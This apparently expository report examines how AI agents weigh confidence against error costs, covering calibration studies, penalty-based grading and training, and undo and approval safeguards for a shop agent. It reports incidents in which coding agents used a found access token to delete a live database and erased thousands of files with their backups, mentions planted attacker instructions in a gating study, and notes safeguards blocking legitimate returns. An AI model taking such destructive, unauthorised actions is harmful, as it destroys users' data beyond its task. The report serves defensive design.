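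If the stated probability contained all the model's information about the patient, adding the model's decision would not improve a forecast of the true diagnosis. Adding it did improve the forecast in all 16 combinations of model and medical problem, though only slightly for the stronger models. The decision cut the forecasting error by about 5 percent on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning, compared with 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether decisions shifted towards diagnosis as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations, and only one clearly broke the pattern.

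*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) is among the sources for the phrase "fairly coherent", but its results mostly suggest the opposite. In the study, seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave probabilities for future events and then bet on the same events at stated market odds. No model bet on the side its own probability favoured more than 79 percent of the time, and the GPT models often bet against it in a majority of cases. Seeing the odds could reasonably move a model's belief towards the market's, but that would only shrink its bet, not reverse it.

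In two further experiments, models' actions were only weakly linked to their confidence. Models with access to a reliable search tool were only somewhat more likely to use it when their confidence was low. When a user told them they were wrong, they sometimes gave up answers they were confident in and defended ones they doubted. Better calibration was only weakly associated with more consistent behaviour (an average correlation of 0.17 across the experiments). A shop that has checked its agent's calibration therefore still has to test the agent's decisions.

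### Why the findings differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers defined success. Suppose the shop's agent decides any refund or deletion request itself when its confidence is at least 85 percent, and escalates the rest. Its actions follow its confidence perfectly, so it would do well in the medical test, which accepts any consistent weighing of the costs. It would fail the penalty test because it uses the same threshold whether an error costs 50 dollars or 2,000.

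*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same group, supports this explanation. It used the same four models and medical problems but inferred the costs from the models' decisions. For example, a model that diagnoses a disease whenever it puts the probability above 20 percent is treating a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. The models' decisions were substantially consistent with the inferred costs, but all four models had difficulty describing those costs accurately and adopting different ones when the prompt specified them. The contrast can't be due to the models or the medical problems, since both were the same.

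The choice of model explains less than one might expect. GPT-5-mini was tested in both RiskEval and the escalation study. In RiskEval, only 26 percent of its decisions on Humanity's Last Exam matched its stated confidence when penalties were high. In the escalation study, it chose correctly 87 percent of the time when it was given an accuracy figure, a stated cost and more reasoning. The two measures differ slightly, but the gap is too wide for that to be the main reason. Stronger models do seem to do somewhat better within a single experiment, as they did in the medical one.

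The task matters more, in particular whether the model has to estimate the probability itself. Models did well in Wu and colleagues' gamble, where they were given the odds. In Pal and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o and both Gemini models placed the best possible bet every time on a fair coin, but became inconsistent when they had to estimate the probability of world events themselves. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), which also tested models under stated penalties, reported that DeepSeek's reasoning model often acknowledged uncertainty but rarely abstained because of it.

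The prompt also affects how often a model's actions fit its stated probabilities. In *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, six small models of up to 12 billion parameters stated a probability and chose an action in the same response. When the prompt asked for a short answer, between a quarter and a half of the actions contradicted the stated probability. When it asked the models to compare the expected values step by step, the rate fell to 5 to 8 percent for three of the models but was still 15 to 50 percent for the other three.

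If the prompt states a confidence threshold, the model doesn't have to work one out from the costs. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) includes a test in which the prompt told the model to choose an answer, rate its confidence and give the answer only if its confidence exceeded a stated figure. The paper describes confidence as a signal that the model compares with a threshold, and its title claims that confidence has a causal effect on behavior. If so, an instruction to escalate below 90 percent confidence may work better than a statement that an error costs 50 dollars, though none of these studies compared the two directly.

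Models may follow their own confidence fairly well but be poor at adjusting their threshold to match a stated penalty, which would explain the evidence as a whole. They do better when someone supplies the probability or splits the work into steps. None of the penalty tests included the newest flagship models with full reasoning, so a deployer of such a model should run the test before assuming it has the same weakness.

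### Who should apply the threshold

The shop can leave the decision to the model, prompt the model with the costs, or have separate software apply the threshold.

Leaving the decision to the model requires no cost table and no extra calls. The model can also react to details that no table covers, such as a customer's mention that her accountant needs the records next week. And it may know more than its confidence figure reflects, as the medical experiment showed. But every model has a default threshold that the shop didn't choose and that may change with the next version. That is acceptable for questions about opening hours, which the agent should answer anyway.

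Prompting is inexpensive and easy to change, and it works even when the agent's output is free text that software can't easily sort into refunds and deletions, but its effects are hard to predict. In one study, stating the costs improved GPT-5-mini's decisions by 11 percentage points, while in another, a tenfold increase in the penalty barely changed ten models' decisions. Small models also tend to overlook missing costs. When *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* removed one or both costs from half of its prompts and asked for short answers, the untrained models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11 to 43 percent of cases. If the shop relies on a prompt, it should run the penalty test with its own wording and costs, and have the model make the decision in a separate call.

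Software applies the threshold exactly as written. It can't forget the cost of a deletion, a customer can't talk it into a lower threshold, and if an action has no entry in the cost table, it can escalate by default. The shop can also change a cost without retraining or rewording anything. For refunds, the process would run as follows:

1. The agent drafts a decision but can't carry it out.
2. In a separate call that mentions no costs, it states its confidence, say 92 percent.
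3. The software corrects this figure from past results, to 84 percent in the earlier example.
4. It looks up the costs of an error and a handover, works out the threshold of 90 percent, and sends the case to staff.

The second step should leave out the costs because, in the study of small models, mentioning the payoffs shifted the stated probabilities by 10 to 27 percentage points beyond random variation, depending on the model and prompt.

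This design's weakness is that it depends on the confidence figure. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that the figure reflects how committed a model is to its answer more than whether the answer is right. If so, a wrong answer the model is committed to can pass the threshold even after the correction in step 3. A threshold of 99.75 percent is also of little use if the agent reports either 99 or 100. Deletions should therefore go to staff until the shop has the evidence to trust the agent with them.

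The shop can combine the model's judgment with the software by escalating whenever the confidence is too low or the agent asks for a person. Lei and colleagues found that stated confidence added useful information to the model's choice to answer or refuse, and the medical experiment showed that the choice also added information to the confidence. Suppose the agent asks to hand over a refund although its corrected confidence is 95 percent. At that confidence, the expected loss is 2.50 dollars, less than the 5 dollars a handover costs. But if the shop's records show that the agent is right in only 80 percent of the cases where it asks for help, the expected loss is 10 dollars and the handover is worth paying for.

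## Training and grading that make wrong answers costly

Software can apply the shop's threshold, but it still depends on the model's answers and confidence figures. A developer can also train the model itself to withhold an answer when an error would have serious consequences. Most current testing and training encourages models to answer anyway.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while abstaining scores 0. Guessing never scores lower than abstaining, so the best confidence threshold for answering is zero.

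Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, one abstains and the other guesses, getting 4 right and 36 wrong. If graders give one point per correct answer, the model that guesses scores 64 and the one that abstains scores 60. If graders also deducted a point for each wrong answer, the model that guesses would score only 28, while the other would still score 60.

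Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this grading helps explain why models keep producing confident falsehoods, or hallucinations. They first prove that pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text, leads to errors even if every statement in the text is true. The proof uses the model as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a cutoff. When the classifier accepts a false statement, the model will also sometimes write that statement. The model's rate of false statements is therefore at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus two terms that are usually small. For example, birthdays follow no pattern, so no classifier can judge unfamiliar ones well. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent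 of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know a birthday, but developers choose their models and methods partly by scores on tests that penalize that admission. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests, including SWE-bench, in which models repair software. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its rubric an admission of ignorance could still score lower than an answer containing false details.

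A revised version of the paper appeared in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). It compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. According to OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, tests encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations. The effect on developers' choices is inferred from developers' incentives, and the researchers did not measure it.

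### Stating the penalty in each test

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t and a matching penalty in each question. A wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which is the earlier threshold formula solved for the penalty. A target of 75 percent gives a penalty of 3 (the 2025 paper prints 2, which doesn't match its own formula). A target of zero is ordinary grading, with an instruction to make a best guess.

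Exams for people have long deducted points for wrong answers, as several Indian entrance exams do and the American SAT once did. The proposal adds two things for language models. First, the model is told the penalty before it answers. If the penalty is hidden, a model that answers more often scores better under some penalties and one that abstains more often scores better under others, so researchers have to agree on the right penalty before they can say which model is best. If the penalty is stated, a single model can do best at every penalty by adjusting how often it abstains, so the exact choice matters less. Second, the penalties go into the tests developers already compete on, because developers can easily ignore a separate hallucination test.

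The 2026 paper tested this on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, using a simple method to reduce errors. A model answered each question twice, judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table compares this method with answering once.

| Model | Accuracy, single answer | Accuracy, double check | Score with stated penalty of 1, single answer | Score with stated penalty of 1, double check |
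|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The double check lowered every accuracy score, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would drop it. When wrong answers lost a point, it raised every score, even if the researchers didn't tell the models about the penalty, so the deduction alone is enough to change that decision. All four models also scored higher on single answers when they knew about the penalty, with Grok 4 rising from 0.02 to 0.22.

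The models also abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model's single answers scored below zero, so each model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

### Objections and adoption

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely include a confidence target when they ask a question, so a test that states one is unlike ordinary use. This matters less for the shop, which can put its own target in the agent's instructions. They also acknowledge that the three categories of correct, wrong and abstaining are crude, because they have no place for a useful answer with a hedge and treat all errors as equally bad. Ideally, the penalty would match the harm an error causes in real use, but that harm depends on the application and the user, so no shared test can include it.

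Other researchers doubt that any grading could remove the errors. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) prove that for any list of models that a computer could run, there is a set of questions and correct answers on which every model fails at least once. The proof defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. But it also counts "I don't know" as a failure, so it doesn't show that a model must state falsehoods. A model that always abstained would state none, though it would be useless. Mohsin and colleagues also list grading that rewards guessing among the causes of hallucination, so the two groups disagree less than their titles suggest.

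Established tests have been slow to adopt such scoring. The 2026 paper still found that only one of the ten tests gave any credit for uncertainty. Penalties have mostly appeared in newer, specialised tests, such as AA-Omniscience and UtilityBench. Kalai and colleagues mention a recent "net score" that adds 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one. Under that score, an agent gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50 percent confident, well below the 90 percent the shop needs for refunds. A deployer should therefore weight the results by its own costs, as in the earlier comparison of Fable and Carbon.

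### Rewarding "I don't know" during training

Many models learn to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A program gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This scoring rewards guessing, as the tests do, but here the reward changes the model directly. *Honesty over Accuracy* cites several studies in which models were worse at abstaining after this training than before it. One of them, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), found that reasoning models often gave a definite answer even when their reasoning expressed uncertainty.

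*Honesty over Accuracy* also tested whether a stated penalty could undo this habit. The researchers gave 11 models from 2024 and 2025 school-level maths, medical exam and graduate-level science questions, with no penalty and with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 for a wrong answer. On the 1,273 medical questions, no model abstained at any penalty, although their error rates ranged from 6 to 36 percent. Penalties had more effect on the science questions, where GPT-4o abstained on 5 percent without a penalty and 21 percent at a penalty of 100. In one maths answer, DeepSeek-V3 reasoned that "I don't know" was the safest reply, then submitted a wrong figure. The four models in the Nature experiment adjusted more, probably because they were newer and the questions were obscure.

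The paper's remedy, Reinforced Hesitation, changes the scores used in training:

1. The developer adds an instruction to each problem that permits "I don't know".
2. The model makes eight attempts at the problem.
3. A program compares each final answer with the known solution. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses lambda. An answer in the wrong format loses half of lambda.
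4. The training software makes attempts that scored above the average for that problem more likely, and attempts that scored below it less likely.

Suppose four of the eight attempts are right, three are wrong and one abstains. With lambda at 0, the average score is 0.5, so training discourages the abstention just as much as the wrong answers. With lambda at 1, the average is 0.125, and training still discourages abstaining. That is reasonable, because four of the model's seven answers were right, which is more than the 50 percent threshold. With lambda at 10, the average is −3.25, so the abstention is well above average and training encourages it.

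The shop's costs fit this scheme. A correct refund decision costs nothing, an escalation costs 5 dollars and a wrong decision costs 50. Writing these costs as negative payoffs, adding 5 dollars to each and dividing by 5 gives scores of 1, 0 and −9, without changing which choice is best. For deletions, the same steps give a lambda of 399.

The researchers first trained Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. With lambda at 0, about 15 percent of its answers were wrong and it almost never abstained. With lambda at 1, 2 or 5, fewer than 2 percent were wrong, according to the paper's main text. Those models abstained on 5 to 10 percent of the easy puzzles and 60 to 95 percent of the hard ones, so they had learned which puzzles to avoid. A caption in the appendix gives much higher error rates for some penalties, so the exact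 puzzle figures are uncertain.

With lambda at 20, the model abstained on everything. The fourth step may explain this, because if all eight attempts abstain, they all earn the average score and training reinforces none of them. With lambda at 10, the model abstained on 97 percent of the easy puzzles about a quarter of the way through training, but this later fell to 10 percent.

The researchers then trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems:

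| Lambda | Implied threshold | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.75% | 95.8% |

Raising lambda from 0 to 1 removed nearly half of the wrong answers and reduced correct answers by less than one per hundred problems. Raising it from 5 to 10 removed another 2.5 wrong answers per hundred but also removed 19 correct ones.

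Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much an error costs. If refund requests gave the same results, a hundred of them would cost the shop about 572 dollars with the model trained at 0, 343 dollars with the one trained at 1, and 309 dollars with the one trained at 10. Sending all hundred to staff would cost 500 dollars, which is less than using the model trained at 0, which never learned to abstain. For a hundred deletions, even the most cautious model would cost more than 5,600 dollars, mostly because of its 2.75 errors.

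These figures may make the results look slightly better than they are, because the researchers used the same problems to choose which stage of each training run to report. The pattern also appeared on medical questions, including a set the models had not trained on.

### One model for several penalties

Training a separate model for each penalty is inconvenient, so the researchers also trained one model on all of them. The prompt for each training problem stated a penalty, lambda, chosen at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. The finished model abstained more when the prompt stated a higher penalty, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained models.

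A model trained with lambda fixed at 3.6, the average of the five penalties, did slightly better than the one given the penalty in its prompt. This supports the researchers' explanation that training treated the changing penalties partly as random noise. A wrong answer lost 10 points on one occasion and 1 on another. Until the model connects the number in the prompt with the size of the loss, its best strategy is to treat every error as carrying the average penalty. That gives a confidence threshold of about 78 percent, which is too low when the penalty is 10 and too high when it is 1. *Honesty over Accuracy* reports that a similar method, BCRL, also failed to make a model adjust to a threshold in its prompt.

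The shop would therefore need different models for refunds and deletions, or would have to apply the threshold outside the model. The fine-tuning experiment in *Act or Escalate?* suggested that training on worked calculations may be a better way to teach one model to use changing costs.

### Passing questions to a bolder model

The separate models can also be used in sequence. Each question goes first to the most cautious model, trained with lambda at 10. If it abstains, the question goes to the model trained at 5, then to those trained at 2, 1 and 0, until one answers. On MATH, this sequence gave 90.0 percent correct answers and used an average of 1.58 models per problem. Taking the most common of 16 answers from the model trained at 0 gave 91.1 percent but required about ten times as many calls.

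The sequence recovered nearly all the coverage lost with the cautious model. Compared with that model alone, it added about 27 correct answers and 7 wrong ones per hundred problems. The bolder models therefore answered about 79 percent of the questions passed to them correctly, far below the refund threshold. At the shop's prices, those 7 errors would cost $360, while sending the same questions to staff would cost about $172. The sequence would be cheaper than staff only if each escalation cost more than about $10.50.

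Leaving out the boldest model reduced wrong answers to 6.9 percent, with 88.5 percent correct and 4.6 percent abstentions. The model trained with lambda at 1 achieved close to the same results alone, so a deployer should compare a sequence of models with its best single member before paying for several.

Asking the same model again after it abstains has a similar effect, because its reasoning varies between attempts. An agent that retries until it gets an answer gradually loses the effect of its threshold. On the logic puzzles, allowing the model trained at 1 up to 64 attempts raised its correct answers from 77.5 to 92.5 percent and its wrong answers from 3 to 7 percent.

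### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can train a model to state its confidence accurately and let software decide whether to use the answer, instead of training the model to abstain. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) does this by adding a Brier term to the reward for a correct answer. The Brier score squares the gap between confidence and result.

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right, and the model states a confidence of q. If the answer is right, the reward is 1 − (1 − q)². If it is wrong, the reward is −q². The average reward is

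p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its actual chance of being right. A model with an 80 percent chance of being right earns 0.64 on average by stating 80 percent, 0.60 by stating 100 percent and 0.55 by stating 50 percent.

The penalty must use the squared gap between confidence and result, because the plain gap would train a model to exaggerate its confidence. With the plain gap, a model with an 80 percent chance of being correct would lose 0.32 on average by stating 80 percent, but only 0.20 by stating 100 percent. The reward for correctness is also needed. With the Brier term alone, a model could give an answer it knew to be wrong, state 0 percent confidence and lose nothing. With both parts, that answer scores 0, while an answer with probability p of being correct scores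 p² on average if the model states its confidence honestly.

The incentive to state confidence accurately is weak near the top of the scale, where the shop needs it most. A model that has a 99 percent chance of being right but states 100 percent loses only 0.0001 points on average. For a deletion, that small exaggeration would lead the agent to accept an expected loss of 20 dollars when an escalation costs 5. Training with a Brier term could therefore produce confidence figures that are good for refunds but too coarse for deletions.

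*Honesty over Accuracy* compared Reinforced Hesitation on MATH with its own version of this method, which abstained whenever the stated confidence was below the threshold for the penalty. The two scored about the same when errors carried no penalty, but Reinforced Hesitation scored higher when they did, particularly at high penalties. It used a separate model for each penalty, though, and the comparison comes from the researchers who proposed it. The confidence method needs only one model, and the shop can change its error costs or correct the confidence figures without retraining. For a shop with many kinds of action, that flexibility is probably worth a somewhat lower score.

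### Teaching a model to act on stated costs

A model can state a sensible probability and still choose the wrong action. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, published in October 2026, trains models separately on using a probability to choose an action. The researchers built 200 cases from 20 public datasets about subjects such as finance, medicine and equipment failure. They asked each model five times for the probability of an event, without mentioning costs, and averaged the answers. They then kept the facts the same, varied the costs, and trained the model to repeat its own probability and choose the action with the lower expected cost.

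Suppose the shop's model estimates a 40 percent chance that a thief has entered an account. If a needless freeze costs 30 dollars and a missed theft costs 150, the threshold for freezing the account is 17 percent, and the correct answer in the training example is "40 percent, freeze". If the two costs are swapped, the threshold is 83 percent and the correct answer is "40 percent, don't freeze". Only the costs differ between the two examples, so the model has to use them to get both right.

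In other examples, the researchers replaced one or both costs with irrelevant details of the same length. The shop's prompt might give the cost of a missed theft but replace the cost of a needless freeze with the time a freeze takes to set up. The model should then give its 40 percent estimate, name the missing cost and make no decision.

The table gives the range across the study's six small models before and after training.

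| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in stated probability when costs appear, beyond random variation (short answers) | 16 to 24 points | 2 to 12 points |
| Decisions that contradict the stated probability (three strongest models, step-by-step answers, familiar ways of presenting costs) | 5 to 8% | under 2% |
| Correctly identifying which costs are missing, if any (short answers) | 11 to 43% | 85 to 99.7% |

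The skill carried over well to new subjects. After training on short answers, five of the six models made at most 3 percentage points more decision errors in unfamiliar domains than in familiar ones, and the sixth made fewer. The skill carried over less well to new ways of presenting the costs, such as bets when the training had used insurance premiums. When the whole type of presentation was new, 16 to 43 percent of decisions in short answers still contradicted the model's own probability. Three of the models trained on step-by-step answers did worse on such prompts than before training. A developer should therefore include the deployer's own way of stating costs in the training examples.

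Learning to notice missing costs also interfered with using the costs that were provided. Models trained to do both in a short answer chose wrongly in 12 to 27 percent of the cases where the costs were complete. Splitting the work between two trained models was the most accurate arrangement for five of the six models. One checked whether the costs were complete and passed complete cases to the other, which made the decision. For those five, this arrangement handled 88 to 99 percent of cases correctly from start to finish. Without training, no model exceeded 30 percent with short answers.

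The training teaches a model to act consistently with its own probability estimates, but not to make those estimates more accurate. Each example uses the model's estimate whether or not it is realistic, so an overconfident model learns to act on its overconfidence.

### From test questions to refunds and deletions

Reinforced Hesitation and the Brier reward both require a way to check each answer. Maths problems have known solutions, but for refunds the shop would have to rely on decisions by its staff, which are sometimes wrong. High penalties magnify the effect of those mistakes. Suppose an agent is always right, but the records mark 2 percent of its decisions as errors. With lambda at 9, it still earns an average of 0.80 points per refund, so it learns to decide. With lambda at 399, it loses an average of 7 points per deletion, so it learns never to delete anything.

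An agent trained that way would be safe but useless for deletions, and the shop might not notice if it measured only wrong answers. The shop should also track how many requests the agent escalates and how many of those it would have decided correctly. On MATH, about three quarters of the abstentions at the highest penalty replaced answers that would have been correct. Abstaining was still the better choice at a penalty of 10, but at a penalty of 1 it would have lowered the score.

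A penalty chosen during training can also become outdated. If the shop's staff get busier and an escalation costs 10 dollars instead of 5, the right lambda for refunds drops from 9 to 4. A shop that uses a commercial model may have no way to retrain it.

There is little evidence on long tasks with tools. The training experiments above used single questions or single decisions. An agent handling a return might take 20 steps and receive one score at the end, which doesn't identify the step that went wrong. The value of abstaining also changes during such a task. Stopping before the agent has changed anything may only lead to an escalation, but stopping after it has cancelled a customer's order leaves the customer worse off than before. The reward would have to include a penalty for whatever the agent leaves half finished.

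OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, described earlier, are closer to this kind of work. But Astra's training to be careful isn't the only difference between it and the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from that training.

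## Limiting and repairing the damage from wrong actions

Even a carefully trained agent with corrected confidence figures will sometimes take a wrong action. For deletions, the threshold allows one error in 400, and the shop might need most of a year to find out whether its agent is that accurate. It can avoid this problem by reducing the harm a wrong deletion does.

Suppose the shop replaces deletion with a 30-day suspension. The account stops working at once, but the customer can get everything back by replying to an email before the software erases the data at the end of the 30 days. A wrong suspension costs 20 dollars in staff time and annoyance. One wrongly suspended customer in a hundred doesn't notice in time and suffers the full 2,000 dollar loss, which adds an average of 20 dollars per wrong suspension. The error cost is therefore 40 dollars, and the threshold falls from 0.9975 to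 1 − 5/40, or 0.875.

The shop now depends much less on the agent's confidence figure. If the agent reports 99.8 percent confidence but is right only 95 percent of the time, deleting accounts immediately has an expected loss of 100 dollars per request. Suspending them instead has an expected loss of 2 dollars, which is still less than the 5 dollar cost of a handover. The shop also needs less evidence before it trusts the agent, because 23 suspensions in a row without an error are enough, compared with about 1,200 deletions.

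Because of the delay, a customer who wants her data deleted has to wait a month, and a breach in that time could expose it. However, a suspension locks out a thief immediately.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) makes the general point that a better model cannot recall a payment that has already settled. Once an agent has done something it can only compensate for, someone has to bear the burden of compensation. The proof follows directly from the definitions, but the paper's practical advice to give tools an undo or move the irreversible step later is useful, and the suspension does both.

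### A deletion with no undo

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental businesses. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, the agent was Cursor, reportedly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and its task concerned a test environment. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by Abdelwahab for the hosting company, Railway, reports that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a storage volume, apparently as a step towards fixing something unrelated.

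Railway kept volumes for 48 hours when customers deleted them through its dashboard, but the agent used the API, which deleted the volume immediately. Eleven days earlier, another customer had lost a volume the same way, and a Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard.

Railway at first seemed unable to help PocketOS but restored the data within days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). A 48-hour delay on every route to deletion would have reduced the accident to a short outage. A token limited to the test environment, which Railway offered, would probably have prevented it, but the agent used one that covered the whole account. A confidence threshold might not have helped, because the agent had judged the deletion reasonable.

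Railway has since added the delay to its programming interface. According to Abdelwahab, the software calculates when the deletion is due and marks the volume instead of erasing it. The delay protects only against deletion of the volume. In another thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer asked for the same recovery after a command inside the database had erased its contents, but someone replied that the two scenarios were very different. The shop should therefore list every way its agent could erase an account, including direct database commands, and check that each one has the delay.

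### Sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them

For each action its agent can take, the shop works through six steps:

1. Classify the action by whether anyone can undo it.
2. Save the state it will change.
3. Preview the change, or hold it until someone applies it.
4. Cap the amount and the rate.
5. Require a person's approval if nobody can undo the action.
6. Verify the result.

For the first step, *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes. The last column of the table adds examples from the shop.

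| Class | What recovery takes | Default policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act | Look up an order |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved state, before any outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | Edit an internal note |
| R2, compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Order a replacement that the shop can cancel for a fee |
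| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to access | Ask every time | Suspend an account |
| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Never act alone | Erase an account |

The class depends on both the tool and the details of the call, because the same database tool can read a record or erase it. Any call the software doesn't recognise counts as R4.

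The classes don't measure harm. A suspension is R3 because it takes away a customer's access, yet a wrong one costs only 40 dollars. A deployer can lower a class if it records the reason, as the shop could for suspensions, but it can never lower the class of a disclosure. Assigning a class also takes judgment. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the sender can send a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi count any intended delivery to an outsider as irreversible. The first view suits a mistaken refund notice, and the second suits an email that gives away a customer's home address.

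Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools on 20 servers that use MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They labelled 62 percent as having no effect and 21 percent as irreversible. They could compare their labels with the tool makers' hints for 481 of the tools, and 118 differed. The standard hints have no way to mark an action as compensable.

They then replayed recorded runs to see how often a gate based on the classes would ask for approval. In 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have asked 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. That is nine more than a simple rule that asks before every change. In runs where an attacker had planted instructions, the gate would have stopped all 29 harmful actions they could identify, compared with 18 for the simple rule, but only because it treats reading a web page as a possible leak.

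The paper is a preprint by two researchers at Two Much Labs, the Singapore company behind the classifier, and has had little independent review. One of the two was the only person to review the labels, and mostly approved an AI system's suggestions. Even so, 67 of the 148 reviewed ratings put the tool in a less reversible class than the original label did, and only 6 put it in a more reversible one. A deployer can use the scheme as a starting point but should check the labels for its own tools.

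### Searching for an undo before acting

A fixed label can't reflect circumstances, such as whether a parcel has already left the warehouse. In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a person first lists which tools reverse or compensate for which others. Before each call that would change something, software checks the current records and tries to assemble a sequence of steps that would undo the call. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1, with exact reversals near 1, compensation lower and irreversible effects at 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the software blocks the call if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence.

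Suppose the shop's agent plans to change the size of an ordered jacket and upgrade the delivery. The shop can change the size back at no cost, so that action scores 1. It can cancel the upgrade for a small fee, so that action scores 0.81. The two together score 0.81, and the software allows the plan. If the plan also included sending the customer's details to an outside firm, the score would be 0 and the software would block it.

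Kang and colleagues tested this on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company, using six mostly small models. The average task score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. On airline tasks, four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18. On retail tasks, five of the six models scored lower, and the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The software blocked 150 attempts by that model to process returns of delivered items. Many of those returns may have been legitimate, and a shop needs an agent that can process them.

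The search may not have caused the airline gains. In one variant, the software accepted only exact reversals, and since the airline's tools had none, it refused nearly every change. That variant raised one small model's score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The scores also measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm.

For the shop, failing to find a way to undo an action should lead to a delay or a request for approval, not a refusal. Kang and colleagues built an option that asks the user for consent, but their records weren't reliable enough to report how well it worked. Their search, like Waghmare and Sufi's classes, relies on what people have written about the tools, and it never tests the undo by running it.

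### Saving the old state and restoring it

Undoing an agent's change requires a copy of the original, saved beforehand, but restoring that copy can erase later work. Waghmare and Sufi applied an agent's edit to a text file, let a second writer edit the file, and then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the saved file brought back the original text but erased the second writer's work in all four test files. A three-way merge, which compares the saved original with both later versions, removed only the agent's edit when the two changes were in separate paragraphs. When both changes were on the same line, it left the file for a person to resolve.

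The same thing can happen to a customer record. Suppose the agent enters a wrong delivery address at nine o'clock, the customer adds a phone number at ten, and staff notice the address at eleven. If they restore the whole record to its state before nine, they lose the phone number. The software should instead restore only the old address, and only if the field still contains what the agent entered. In the researchers' database tests, this conditional undo kept all later changes.

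An undo command can also fail in particular circumstances. The usual way to reverse a commit in Git, a version-control system, restored everything the researchers measured in ordinary cases but lost the record of an unfinished merge. Reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Each test had only two to four examples, so the results don't show how often such failures happen. A shop that relies on an undo should try it on a test account first, and again after any major change to its software.

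The backup also has to be out of the agent's reach. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a coding agent that deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes, along with the Git history that could have restored them. The developer apparently had no other copy. The story rests on a Reddit post that its author has since deleted, but any agent that can write to both the data and the backup could destroy both.

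### Previews and caps

A preview shows the effects of an action before it happens. For a deletion, the shop's preview could list the account type and the stored records, so that three years of a bookkeeper's invoices would stand out. Staging goes further by holding the change until someone applies it. Railway's dashboard, for example, collects changes to a project and shows the differences before any change takes effect.

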